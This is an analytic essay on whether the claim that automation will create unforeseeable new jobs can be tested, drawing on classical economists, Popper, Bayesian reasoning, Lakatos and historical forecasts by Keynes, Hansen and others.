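# Can the claim that unforeseeable new jobs will appear be tested?

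## What the new-jobs argument claims

Economists often argue that when machines take over people's work, new kinds of paid human work will replace it, although nobody can name them in advance. They made this new-jobs argument about power looms and tractors, and they now make it about artificial intelligence. It has obvious historical support, since the rich countries mechanized most of their farming and much of their manufacturing, and most of their working-age adults still have jobs. But a prediction of unnamed jobs at an unnamed date is hard to disprove, so whether the argument can be tested depends largely on whether it comes with a deadline, a number of jobs and a level of pay.

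Spelled out, the argument is a chain of five steps:

1. Machines cut the cost of making something.
2. The saving leaves somebody with more to spend. Buyers pay lower prices, or owners collect higher profits.
3. The extra money goes to things people did not buy before, or bought less of, and making those things involves new tasks.
4. Employers hire people for the new tasks instead of using machines.
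5. The workers who lost their old jobs get the new ones.

Jean-Baptiste Say, in *A Treatise on Political Economy*, first published in French in 1803, illustrated most of this chain with the printing press. He reckoned that one printer did the work of 200 copyists, so the press left 199 of every 200 copyists without work. But printed books were cheap and easy to read, more people wrote them, and soon there were more printers than there had ever been copyists. Including type-founders, paper-makers, bookbinders and booksellers, Say guessed that books employed 100 times as many people as before.

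He admitted that he was guessing, and his guess was about the number of jobs. The example doesn't follow the copyists themselves, so it would also fit a case in which a paper mill hired somebody else's son twenty years later. The chain can hold up to the point where people are hired for new tasks and still leave the displaced workers with nothing.

### Tasks, jobs and the labor share

Economists who study automation mostly reason about tasks, the individual activities that make up a job. A travel agent looks up fares, issues tickets and calms clients who have missed a connection. A booking website takes over the first two tasks but not the third.

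Machines that take over tasks reduce the demand for labor, which economists call the displacement effect. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, give the example of AT&T, which installed mechanical telephone switching in one American city after another between 1920 and 1940. The number of telephone operators in a city fell by 50 to 80 percent within a decade of the change. The opposite is the reinstatement effect, in which demand for labor rises because new tasks appear that people do better or more cheaply than machines. Economists count what they call new work by tracking when occupations first appear in the US Census Bureau's index, as "cybersecurity analyst" did in 2018. Autor and colleagues also list new work that doesn't come from technology, such as that of drama therapists and conference planners.

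The labor share is the fraction of income that goes to workers. If a bakery's bread sells for $100,000 more than the flour and fuel cost, and the bakers earn $60,000 of that, the labor share is 60 percent. If a new oven then lets the owner dismiss half the bakers while sales and other costs stay the same, the labor share drops to 30 percent.

Technological unemployment means joblessness caused by labor-saving technology, but its definition varies. Küsters and Schneider (2025), in *What is Technological Unemployment*, examined all 153 articles in twelve leading economics journals that mention the term, and found most of the definitions short and imprecise. The *Oxford Dictionary of Economics* applies it to particular types of worker whose skills have become redundant, while an influential 2002 article by Postel-Vinay applies it to the unemployment rate of the whole economy. If typesetters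 lose their trade while national unemployment stays flat, that is technological unemployment by the dictionary's definition but not by Postel-Vinay's. Authors also disagree about how long the joblessness has to last. Küsters and Schneider still found a surprising degree of agreement in the journals that technology can cause unemployment, contrary to the popular idea that economists have ruled it out.

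### Say, Ricardo and Marx

Nineteenth-century writers debated the same chain of steps under the name "theory of compensation", the idea that new demand makes up for the work that machines remove. Say acknowledged that machines hurt people, but he thought several things reduced the harm. New machines spread slowly, so people have time to prepare. Building them takes labor; for example, a city that replaces its water-carriers with pipes needs masons and smiths to lay them. Goods also become cheaper for everybody, including the displaced workers.

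The idea that new work cannot be foreseen also appears in Say. He wrote that the plough released workers from the fields and so helped to supply people with luxuries of which they "would otherwise never have had any conception." He also considered the extreme case in which machinery replaces all human labor, and it did not trouble him because total output would be the same. He did not explain how people without wages would come to own any of that output.

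David Ricardo, the leading English economist of the time, at first agreed. In *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, he recalls his old reasoning with an example about stockings. If machinery quadruples the output of stockings and demand only doubles, some stocking-makers lose their jobs. But the capital that paid them still exists, its owner wants a return on it, and human wants have no clear limit, so the owner will hire the same amount of labor to make something else. Ricardo added a chapter to the third edition, in 1821, to retract this argument.

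His counterexample is a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays workers for the year. The workers produce £15,000 worth of food and other necessities, which leaves a profit of £2,000. One year the capitalist has half of them build a machine, and he ends that year with a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. After he spends his usual £2,000 on himself, he is as rich as before, but the money available for wages has fallen by more than half, from £13,000 to £5,500. He loses nothing as long as the smaller workforce, using the machine, still brings him a profit of £2,000.

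So the chain can break early, between the saving and the spending. Ricardo concluded that the workers' belief that machinery often harms them "is not founded on prejudice and error." But he qualified this heavily, noting that he had assumed a sudden invention, whereas real ones arrive gradually. He also argued that cheaper goods would let capitalists save more, and that those savings would in time employ as many people as before. He opposed any discouragement of machinery because capital would move abroad. After 1821, he still thought compensation was possible, but no longer thought it was inevitable.

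In *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx imagines a carpet manufacturer who employs 100 workers at £30 a year each, dismisses 50 of them, and spends their £1,500 on machinery, which leaves no money to hire anybody. If the machinery had cost only £1,000, the remaining £500 would have hired at most 16 of the 50. Marx accepts that machinery can increase employment in other industries and create new ones, but he denies that this compensates the people dismissed. He argues that the new jobs depend on new capital, that young workers arrive each year to fill them, and that a man who has spent his life on one operation in a carpet factory is worth little in any other trade.

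He also counted the new jobs, which is unusual in this debate. In the 1861 census of England and Wales he found 94,145 people working in gas, telegraphs, photography, steam navigation and railways combined, out of a working population that he put at eight million. There were 1,208,648 domestic servants. This is weak evidence against the new-jobs argument, since one count of young industries cannot show how large they will become. It is better evidence about speed, since some thirty years after the first railway between two English cities, these five prominent new industries employed little more than one worker in a hundred.

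### The lump of labor

People who worry about machines are usually accused of assuming that there is a fixed amount of work to do. The charge dates from 1891, when the British economist David Schloss called this belief the theory of the "Lump of Labour." In *Methods of Industrial Remuneration*, he tells of a dockyard worker who made washers with a boring machine. Once his pay depended on output, the man made about twice as many as before, and he felt guilty: "I am taking away the work of another man." Schloss attributed the guilt to the lump of labour theory, which implied that each worker should do less and leave some work for the others. He thought this as foolish as objecting to machinery. Anyone who took it seriously, he argued, would have to give up steam ploughs for iron ones, then iron ploughs for wooden ones, and finally scratch the ground with their fingers.

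Schloss quotes a labourers' union that forbade its members to do double work because, it said, this left others unemployed. EconoSpeak's *as common as ditchwater* (2016), a post on an economics blog, therefore goes too far in treating the theory of a fixed lump of work as Schloss's own fiction, a class caricature for the readers of a learned journal. But Schloss also reports motives that don't depend on the theory. Unions paid benefits to members who were out of work, and desperate men undercut wages. A worker could fear these effects simply because he believed that new work would not come soon enough.

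The American economist Robert Hoxie made a similar point in 1917, in a passage that Angry Bear's *Hoxie on “Fixed Group Demand Theory” (the “lump of labor”)* (2017) reprints. Hoxie wrote that the economists' reply is valid for society as a whole and in the long run, but that for the workers "there is no society as a whole."

### The argument in 2026

In May 2026 David George, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, restated the case in *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, published by the firm. He calls the fear of mass unemployment from AI the old lump-of-labor fallacy "with updated branding." He agrees with the pessimists that the price of cognition is collapsing, but argues that when an important input becomes cheap, people use more of it, new products become viable and demand expands. Keynes expected a 15-hour week, he notes, but people found new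 things to do instead. George concludes that AI will create jobs "we haven't even conceived of yet."

His evidence is mostly historical. Farming employed about a third of American workers in the early twentieth century and about 2 percent by 2017, while farm output nearly tripled and the workers moved into factories, offices and hospitals. Spreadsheets eliminated about a million American bookkeeping jobs, while the country gained about 1.5 million financial analysts. Travel agency payrolls have halved since 2000, but the share of Americans in work, adjusted for aging, is about the same. The remaining agents' pay has risen from 87 to 99 percent of the average.

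George concedes more than his title suggests. He accepts that some jobs will disappear, that there will be "painful transitions," and that entry-level jobs in occupations exposed to AI have become harder to find. But he rejects the idea of permanent unemployment across the whole economy.

The examples show that large occupations have shrunk without mass unemployment. They are weaker evidence that the people who lost the work found other work. George says that the former travel agents found other work, but his evidence is the national employment rate, which would be the same if many of them had retired early and younger people had taken jobs elsewhere. The bookkeeping figures also don't show what happened to the people who lost the work.

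George's claim that the pessimists' story "only works if you assume human wants and ideas suddenly freeze" is also flawed, because the story works just as well if wants keep growing and machines satisfy them. The economist Anton Korinek holds a position close to this. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’*, quotes him as saying that with artificial general intelligence "labor itself becomes optional for the economy." Lichtenberg, an editor at *Fortune*, also points out that Andreessen Horowitz has invested billions in AI, which is a reason to check George's evidence carefully but not to dismiss it.

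Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which interviews many people from technology and science. They found 120 conclusions about AI and employment, of which 66 were optimistic, 36 pessimistic and 18 neutral. The claim that new jobs have historically made up for automation appeared in ten lines of reasoning, from eight speakers. A related claim, that AI will take the routine tasks and move people up to better ones, appeared in eighteen, from seventeen speakers. Only two speakers argued directly that AI breaks the historical pattern and will destroy more jobs than it creates.

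One podcast is a narrow sample, and its guests are hardly typical of the public. The more useful result is that Koçak and colleagues classed nearly half of the root disagreements on employment as disputes over forecasts, and under a tenth as disputes over present facts.

### Where the lump-of-labor reply falls short

Schloss never said why the amount of work should grow. Autor and colleagues supply the reasoning that economists usually have in mind: higher productivity raises people's purchasing power, their appetite for goods has no limit, and so the demand for labor has none either. They call this less "ironclad" than it appears, because it takes for granted that workers go on receiving the same share of what the economy produces. The relation is simple arithmetic:

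total pay of workers = labor share × national income

If national income is 100 and labor's share is 60 percent, workers receive 60. If machines then double income to 200 and the share holds, workers receive 120, and the demand for labor has kept pace with productivity. If the share instead falls to 30 percent, workers still receive 60, even though total spending has doubled. If wants are unlimited, somebody will spend the extra 100, but that spending need not pay for any human work.

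Labor's share of income held roughly steady for much of the twentieth century, and economists came to regard this as a regularity. Since the early 2000s the share has fallen in many industrialized countries. The fall was steepest in the United States, at about 6 percentage points, or a tenth of the earlier level. A drop of a tenth offsets only the first 11 percent or so of productivity growth, and workers as a group still gain from any growth beyond that. But the fall shows that the share, which the argument treats as constant, can change.

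Autor and colleagues argue that older economic models, in which machines replace labor smoothly and only in part, have trouble producing such a quick fall. Task-based models produce it easily because in them a machine can completely replace people in one task after another. On their own, though, these models predict that the labor share will mostly decline and that people will crowd into an ever narrower range of work. In fact, the share has risen in some decades and fallen in others, and the variety of jobs has grown. Autor and colleagues argue that the models get this wrong because they leave out new work.

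That saves the new-jobs argument only if the expertise new work requires stays scarce. Autor and colleagues reason that new work supports pay when it calls for expertise that is both scarce and necessary to make something people will buy. Machines that could supply the same expertise cheaply would end the scarcity. Autor and colleagues cite the economist Wassily Leontief, who in 1983 compared workers to the farm horses that tractors first made less important and then eliminated, in a century when demand for food kept rising.

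## What would count as showing it wrong

The philosopher of science Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. He came to this view by comparing Albert Einstein with the psychoanalysts Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he was struck by how risky Einstein's theory was. It implied that light bends toward massive bodies, which seemed highly improbable under the physics of the time, and the astronomer Arthur Eddington's 1919 measurements could have shown that it doesn't. Popper could imagine no human behavior that would contradict Freud or Adler. Their theories seemed strong because they could explain anything, but he considered this their main weakness. He wrote that a real test requires people to lay down the "criteria of refutation" before they look.

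The reason is that a general statement is easier to refute than to prove. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction* gives the example "all metals conduct electricity." One piece of metal that doesn't conduct refutes it, but no number of conducting pieces can prove it, because the next piece might be different. Proving it would require searching everywhere, which is possible only if there are a finite number of places and times to search.

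The opposite statement is "there is a metal that does not conduct electricity." One piece of such a metal would prove it. Refuting it would require showing that every metal everywhere conducts, which no amount of data can do. So a "there is" statement with no limits of place or time can be proved but never refuted. Popper's example of a statement that can contradict a law of physics has such limits, because it places a perpetual motion machine in a particular region of space and time, where people can look for it.

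The bare claim that new jobs will appear can't be refuted, because it has no deadline. It means only that people will at some point do paid work of kinds that don't exist now, so if no such work has appeared by 2030, the speaker can point to 2040. The claim is also so weak that in practice it will come true almost at once, since the Census Bureau keeps adding job titles to its index.

A more ambitious claim is that new work will eventually make up for every loss. It sets no deadline, so nobody can refute it, and machines may always cause another loss, so nobody can prove it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many scientific hypotheses can't be proved or refuted either, and Popper accepted that a theory that fails his test may still be enlightening. But a bookkeeper deciding whether to retrain needs to know more than that new work will eventually appear.

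### What a date, a number, a wage and a named group add

A deadline limits the search for new jobs to a fixed period, but it doesn't make the claim much easier to refute by itself, because a single new job title would fulfil "some new jobs will appear by 2036." The claim also needs a quantity. The number of new jobs is a poor one, since an economy can create a million jobs while it loses two million. The share of adults in work is a better measure because it reflects both gains and losses.

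Even then, people might keep working only by accepting much lower pay. Adding a wage floor to the claim excludes that outcome. Total employment can also hold up while the people who lost their jobs never work again, as may have happened to the copyists in Say's story of the printing press, since he did not trace what became of them. To exclude that, the claim has to name the group it is about.

| Version | What would refute it | What could happen even if it is true |
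|---|---|---|
| Bare: some new jobs will appear at some time | Nothing | Most adults are out of work |
| Employment: the share of adults in work falls by no more than a stated amount within a stated period | At the end of the period, the share has fallen by more than that amount | Most people have jobs, at half their old pay |
| Wage: the same, and typical real pay does not fall | The share has fallen too far, or typical real pay is lower than at the start | Displaced workers retire early, and younger people take the new jobs |
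| Displaced-worker: the people who lost their jobs find comparable work within a stated period | At the end of the period, too few of them have comparable work | Employers stop hiring beginners, who therefore never had a job to lose |

The wage version includes the employment version, so anything that refutes the employment version refutes both. The displaced-worker version is independent of the other two, so it can fail while they hold, or the reverse. If it is taken literally, one former typesetter who never works again would refute it. Anyone making this claim should therefore say what proportion of displaced workers must find work, and how close to their old pay counts as comparable.

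The two sides need to agree on two more details in advance. One is how much displacement counts as a test. The new-jobs argument is about what happens when machines take over work, so steady employment in a decade when they take over very little doesn't test it. The other is how to measure employment, since the share of adults in work falls when the population ages or a recession begins, whatever machines are doing. Popper compared accepting an observation to a jury's verdict, which jurors reach by agreed rules and a court may later revise. Here the rules would cover which survey to use, how to adjust it for age, and what to do about a recession. If people choose the rules after seeing the figures, they can choose ones that favor their side.

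### The word "unforeseeable"

Defenders of the argument have a respectable reason for not naming the jobs. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, his book against attempts to predict the course of history, Popper gave a short proof that it cannot be done. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, lays out the steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history.
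2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history of the kind that would resemble theoretical physics.
5. So the people looking for one have misunderstood what is possible.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. Popper's reason for that step was that "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow." He found this convincing in itself but admitted it was not a logical proof, and said he had given a formal proof elsewhere.

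The reasoning applies well to new kinds of work. Someone in 1900 could not have described a cybersecurity analyst's job without knowing about computers, networks and ways of breaking into them. McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he could not know what people would later learn about growing food. Pessimists about AI could be making the same mistake. Being unable to name the jobs of 2050 is not evidence that there won't be any.

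The fact that nobody can name the new jobs yet is not evidence that they will appear. Whether people or machines do the new tasks depends partly on what engineers learn about building machines, which nobody can know in advance. So someone who uses Popper's argument to explain why the jobs can't be named yet can't be certain that people will do those tasks.

Popper also warned against treating trends as laws. Most scientific predictions have the form "if one thing happens, another will follow." Astronomers can make unconditional predictions of eclipses only because the solar system is isolated and its motions repeat. Human society is neither isolated nor repetitive, and its trends can reverse when the conditions that produced them change. "Machines have always led to new work" describes a trend. To turn it into a prediction, a defender would have to identify the conditions that produced the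 trend and argue that they still hold.

The argument also supports less than people tend to use it for. Popper immediately qualified it, accepting that economists can predict that "certain developments will take place under certain conditions." An insurer doesn't know which houses will burn down next year but has a good idea of how many will. Likewise, an economist who can't name the new jobs of 2036 can still forecast what share of adults will be employed that year. So someone who predicts unforeseeable new jobs can't be expected to name them, but can be expected to give a date and a number. In practice, people often use the word "unforeseeable" to excuse leaving out all three, which makes their claim impossible to check.

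Even a careful forecast can turn out wrong because people read it and react to it. McDonough notes that capitalists could read Marx, learn what he thought was wrong with capitalism and take steps to prevent the revolution. Similarly, a government that believed a forecast of mass joblessness might prevent it by subsidizing hiring. A forecaster can deal with this by saying which policies the forecast assumes.

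### Definitions in the economics journals

Economists already have a name for the outcome that would count against the new-jobs argument, technological unemployment, but for the most part they haven't defined it clearly enough to test for it. Of the 153 journal articles that mention the term, Küsters and Schneider excluded 20 that were not research articles or that mentioned it only in a citation. Of the remaining 133 articles, 85 don't define the term. Sixty-seven give no indication of whether it refers to individuals, an occupation or the whole economy, and 95 give no indication of how long the unemployment lasts. Of the 38 that do indicate a duration, 30 discuss only temporary unemployment, three only permanent unemployment, and five both.

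The same data can then confirm the hypothesis or refute it, as with the typesetters who lose their trade while national unemployment stays flat. Duration matters as much as scale. Suppose software puts 10,000 insurance clerks out of work, and 7,000 of them have other jobs two years later. An economist who counts temporary joblessness will find 10,000 cases of technological unemployment, while one who counts only lasting joblessness will find at most 3,000.

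Küsters and Schneider found that authors state or imply that technological unemployment is possible in 97 of the 133 articles, and deny it in only four. But Küsters and Schneider warn that this consensus may rest on a misunderstanding, since authors who never defined the term may mean different things by it. They also found that since 1980 authors have tended to use the term near the start of an article, as a reason for reading on, and much less in the middle, where the analysis is. None of the 43 recent textbooks they examined uses the term.

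Küsters and Schneider's remedy is one core definition with labels attached. Technological unemployment would mean that workers lose their jobs because of new technology or methods and do not immediately find others. An author would then add a scale (individual, occupational or sectoral, or aggregate) and a duration. The 7,000 clerks who found other jobs would be a case of impermanent occupational technological unemployment. Only people looking for work would count, which separates unemployment from what the two call a "post-work world," in which people work less because technology has made them richer.

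The labels for scale would clear up the dispute about the typesetters, but the labels for duration are less successful. Küsters and Schneider define permanent aggregate technological unemployment as a fall in the overall demand for labor "without any subsequent compensation effects." Nobody could ever confirm such a case, because "any subsequent" has no end date and new jobs might still arrive the following year. A stated number of years would solve this, and Küsters and Schneider do allow labels such as "medium-term," based on how long workers typically take to find new jobs.

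Another gap is that their definition ends an episode of impermanent occupational unemployment when the workers find new jobs or choose to leave the labor force. A 58-year-old clerk who gives up looking would help end the episode without having found a job. This is a good reason to measure the share of all adults in work as well as the unemployment rate. But if people became rich enough to stop working by choice, that share would fall and the employment version of the claim would fail, although nobody had suffered. To tell the two cases apart, a survey would have to ask people without jobs whether they want one.

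### Pessimists without dates

"Mass joblessness is coming" is also a "there is" statement, and it is no easier to refute. If unemployment is low in 2030, the pessimist can reply that the machines aren't good enough yet. Unless optimists and pessimists give dates, their claims don't even contradict each other, since mass joblessness could arrive in 2035 and plentiful new jobs in 2060.

*Russell's Teapot*, a 2026 essay from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, accuses the heads of AI companies of a "deluge of unfalsifiable predictions," including predictions of mass unemployment. The title refers to Bertrand Russell's remark that nobody could disprove that a china teapot orbits the sun if it were too small for any telescope to detect. He thought that being unable to disprove the claim was no reason to believe it, and that the burden of proof lay with the person who made it.

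The charge fits some of the essay's examples better than others. The essay lists Sam Altman of OpenAI for suggesting that AI could wipe out entire categories of jobs, a claim with no date or number. Andrew Yang, a former American presidential candidate, expects 20 to 50 percent of the country's 70 million office workers to lose their jobs, but as INET reports it, his forecast has no deadline. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft predicts that AI agents will be able to replace every white-collar job within 18 months. People can check that, though it leaves open whether any employer will replace workers. The essay also quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic on a "white-collar bloodbath" but omits the deadline he attached to his forecast.

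An older example is the 2013 estimate by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. INET compares this estimate with employment in more than 600 occupations from 2013 to 2024 and concludes that it was far off. But Frey and Osborne wrote that these jobs were potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two," and two decades from 2013 end in 2033. People may also keep doing a job that could be automated, for instance because they are cheaper than the machine. The employment figures therefore count against the estimate if it is read as a forecast of job losses within ten years, as many readers took it, but they don't refute what Frey and Osborne wrote. For the same reason, bad employment figures don't refute the bare version of the new-jobs argument.

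INET's own conclusion, that AI will reshape most white-collar jobs and not destroy them, has no time limit either. The disappearance of most of those jobs would refute it, but nobody could ever confirm it, because the jobs might still be destroyed later.

In a fair test, both sides would forecast the same statistic for the same year. Suppose an optimist says that by 2036 the share of adults in work will have fallen by at most 2 percentage points, and a pessimist says it will have fallen by at least 10. They can't both be right, and a fall of 5 points would show both were wrong.

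Russell's rule about the burden of proof applies to predictions of new jobs that nobody can name, as well as to predictions of joblessness with no date. His teapot is an imperfect comparison for new jobs, though, because people have seen new kinds of work appear many times and nobody has ever found a teapot in orbit. The claim that more will appear can therefore have evidence behind it even if it is impossible to refute.

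### Gaining and losing support without refutation

Many philosophers think that evidence usually makes a hypothesis more or less probable, and seldom settles it. Hawthorne, in *Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, describes how this approach starts from likelihoods, meaning how probable the evidence would be if a given hypothesis were true. Evidence that is more likely on one hypothesis than on its rival supports that hypothesis against the rival. Bayes's theorem turns this into a calculation:

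P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis H before the evidence E comes in, and P(H | E) is its probability afterwards. P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E | not H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose AI has sharply reduced the share of adults in work, and Anna believes new jobs will bring it back up one day. She gives no date, so nothing can refute her. She is 90 percent confident that the recovery will come, which leaves a 10 percent chance that it never does. If it comes, she thinks the chance that it does so within ten years is 50 percent, within twenty 80 percent, and within thirty 95 percent.

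Ten years pass without a recovery. If Anna is right, the chance of this was 50 percent, and if she is wrong it was 100 percent. Her confidence should therefore fall to

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 82 percent.

Ben also starts out 90 percent confident, but he expects a slow recovery. He thinks that even if he is right, there is a 95 percent chance he will still be waiting for it after ten years, 90 percent after twenty and 80 percent after thirty.

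| Years without recovery | Anna's chance of still waiting, if she is right | Anna's confidence | Ben's chance of still waiting, if he is right | Ben's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| 10 | 50% | 82% | 95% | 90% |
| 20 | 20% | 64% | 90% | 89% |
| 30 | 5% | 31% | 80% | 88% |

Nothing in thirty years refutes Anna, but by the end she should think she is probably wrong. Ben has lost almost no confidence, because he admitted at the outset that the recovery would probably take more than thirty years. Thirty years is most of a working life, so his optimism is of little use to a displaced worker of 40.

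The arithmetic is the same for a pessimist. Someone who is 30 percent confident that mass joblessness will arrive one day, and who shares Anna's expectations about timing, should be 18 percent confident after ten years without it and 8 percent confident after twenty. All of them have to write down their expectations beforehand, because if Anna adopts Ben's timetable whenever a decade goes against her expectations, her confidence will hardly fall.

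Lists of new job titles are popular but weak evidence for the employment version. New titles would almost certainly keep appearing whether or not there was enough new work for everyone, so even a long list adds little support. High employment some years after machines have taken over a large amount of work is much better evidence, because that outcome would be surprising if the employment version were false.

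Popper would not have accepted this way of reasoning. He argued in 1934 that every theory has a probability of zero, whatever the evidence, and under Bayes's theorem a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. His argument is more persuasive for a law of nature, which covers an unlimited number of cases, than for a claim about one country's employment over thirty years. A weaker point is that Anna and Ben would presumably base their timetables on earlier technologies, and people disagree about whether those are a fair guide to AI.

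### When postponement counts against a theory

Scientists rarely abandon a theory because one prediction fails, and the philosopher Imre Lakatos thought they were often right not to. Copernicus proposed in 1543 that the earth goes round the sun. If it does, nearby stars should seem to shift slightly against distant ones over a year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, astronomers could not detect this shift until 1838, when their telescopes had become good enough. By Popper's standard, they should have dropped the theory long before.

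Lakatos therefore judged what he called research programmes. A programme has a hard core, which its supporters refuse to give up, and a "protective belt" of other assumptions, which they adjust when a prediction fails. The hard core of the new-jobs argument is that human work recovers after machines take over some of it. The protective belt includes assumptions about how quickly people retrain, what else is happening in the economy and whether surveys pick up new kinds of work. If employment hasn't recovered by the promised date, a defender will naturally adjust one of these assumptions.

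Explaining away a failed prediction can be legitimate. When Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted, two astronomers kept the theory and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They calculated where this planet had to be, and an observer in Berlin found Neptune there. Their excuse was good because it led to a new prediction, which came true.

In the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) called a research programme progressive if it predicts surprising facts and some of the predictions succeed. In a degenerating programme, people invent theories only to fit what they already know. His main example of degeneration was Marxism, whose followers had predicted that workers would become poorer and that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrialized society. When workers became richer and the revolution came in Russia, Marxists explained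 both after the fact.

Suppose an optimist predicted a recovery by 2036, the date has passed, and she now says that retraining took longer than she expected. If that is the real reason, displaced workers who have finished retraining should already be finding jobs, and regions with good training programmes should have recovered first. Both predictions can be checked, and if they hold, the missed date counts less against her theory. If she only says that these things take time and moves the date to 2046, she offers nothing new to check. Similarly, if a pessimist explains continued high employment by saying that companies are slow to adopt AI, the companies that adopted it early should have cut their staff.

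Some attempts to rescue a claim from contrary evidence change what its words mean. *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Lakatos, 1968) calls these "content-decreasing" stratagems, which remove a contradiction by reinterpreting the theory so that it claims less. An optimist does this if she starts to count unpaid volunteering as new work, and a pessimist does it if he decides that the new jobs aren't real jobs once employment has held up.

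Lakatos never said how many postponements are too many. He thought a new programme might need decades and a degenerating one could recover. He even thought it honest to stick with a degenerating programme, as long as its supporters "keep the record public." This makes his standard hard to enforce, because a stubborn defender can always say the recovery is about to start. A written timetable like Anna's helps, because it attaches a consequence to each missed date. Although the application to AI is new, Say published his case in 1803 and Ricardo his doubts in 1821, so Lakatos's patience with young programmes does little to help either side.

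A prediction can be a good test even if it takes decades to check. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to work out when a comet would return, and it came back roughly on time, after both men had died. This was a good test because Halley gave a date and because rival theories of comets did not predict the return. Lakatos gave little credit for predictions that everybody shares. If optimists and pessimists both expect AI to take over little work before 2030, they both expect employment to hold up until then, so high employment in 2029 won't favor either side.

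## Published forecasts of where displaced workers would go

People have published forecasts about machines and employment for at least a century, so anyone can compare the older ones with what happened. Some forecasters expected a shortage of work. Others expected plenty of work and said where it would be, usually in services such as shops, schools and hospitals. Few gave both a date and a number, so it makes sense to judge each forecast's direction, size and timing separately.

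### Keynes and the 15-hour week

The best-known forecast comes from the British economist John Maynard Keynes, who published *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) early in the Great Depression. He wrote that the economy was suffering from "growing-pains", not old age. People had found ways to save labor faster than they could find new uses for it. He called the result technological unemployment and considered it "a temporary phase of maladjustment."

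Keynes also made three testable predictions. He predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. Within his readers' lifetimes, farming, mining and manufacturing might need only a quarter of the human effort they then took. Eventually, so little work would be needed that people would share it out, perhaps in a 15-hour week. For his long-range predictions, he assumed no important wars and no important growth in population.

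Neither assumption held, but the prediction about living standards came true. A fourfold to eightfold rise over a century takes growth of 1.4 to 2.1 percent a year. Income per person in Britain and the United States has already more than quadrupled.

The prediction about human effort was more accurate for farming than for manufacturing. In *Technology and the American Economy*, the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress (1966) put productivity growth after the Second World War at 5.7 percent a year in American farming and 2.6 percent in manufacturing. At those rates, the labor needed to produce a bushel of wheat would fall to a quarter of its original level in 25 years, while the labor needed for a manufactured product would take 54 years to fall that far.

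Keynes was most wrong about working hours. According to the commission, Americans worked an average of 2,490 hours in 1929 and 1,999 in 1964, or about 48 and 38 hours a week. If hours had kept falling at that pace, they would reach about 25 a week in 2030. But the decline slowed, and employees of private American companies still average about 34. Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren* calls the prediction "far off the mark," which is fair about the size of the decline, although hours did fall.

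Keynes partly foresaw the reason. He thought that absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbors have, might soon be met, but that relative needs, which people feel because they want to be ahead of their neighbors, might have no limit. People wanted much more than he expected, and they took most of the gains from productivity as goods and services instead of free time. This supports one step of the new-jobs argument, that people spend the money they save on things they did not buy before.

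Keynes predicted a 15-hour working week, which would not reduce the share of adults in work if everybody still had a job. His forecast is often wrongly listed among the failed predictions of mass joblessness. He said unemployment would be temporary, but he didn't say when it would end.

### Did booms supply the new jobs?

The American economist Sumner Slichter had been gloomier in February 1928. Küsters and Schneider recount that he saw employment falling in factories and on the railroads. Because he thought the business cycle was coming under control, he blamed much of the unemployment on technology and concluded that this problem "will be with us permanently." The stock market crashed twenty months later and unemployment stayed high for a decade, but this was in large part because of the slump he had thought less likely. The United States had full employment by the mid-1940s.

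Other writers of the period knew where new work was appearing but doubted there would be enough of it. According to *Unemployment in the United States*, an interwar text, service jobs had been increasing for a decade but were "not nearly enough" to make up for the change in manufacturing. New industries had absorbed some workers, but the car industry, the most prominent of them, hired and fired more erratically than any other. In *The Decline of American Capitalism*, a Marxist work of 1934, Corey accepted that industry had in the past absorbed more workers than it displaced, but he denied that this was any answer to the unemployment of his own time.

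In 1931, the economists Paul Douglas and Aaron Director argued that technological unemployment could last only while spending moved from one product to another and workers moved between industries. Neisser (1942) explains that they applied to labor an old principle associated with Say, that there can't be too much of everything at once because people sell things in order to buy others.

Alvin Hansen, an American specialist in business cycles, argued in *Institutional Frictions and Technological Unemployment* (1931) that it is a fallacy to think labor-saving improvements reabsorb workers simply by releasing purchasing power. Suppose a machine saves a shoe factory $1,000 a week in wages, and the factory cuts its prices by the same amount. Its customers have $1,000 more to spend on other things, but the workers it dismissed have $1,000 less. Total spending hasn't risen, so the price cut alone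 doesn't pay for new jobs. Hansen went on to examine when workers would be reabsorbed, and considered prices, wages, credit and interest rates.

Hansen himself explained employment mainly by investment. According to *From business cycle theory to the theory of employment* (Backhouse, 2017), he came to think in the 1920s that inventions and population growth created opportunities to invest. Companies rushed to take them, which produced a boom, and when the opportunities ran out, investment fell and a slump followed. On this view, new jobs come mostly in booms, and a worker who loses his job to a machine in a slump may wait years for another. The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter wrote in 1939 that the American economy had absorbed much more technological unemployment in the 1920s than it created. He added that many of the workers waited a long time for new jobs and ended up with worse ones.

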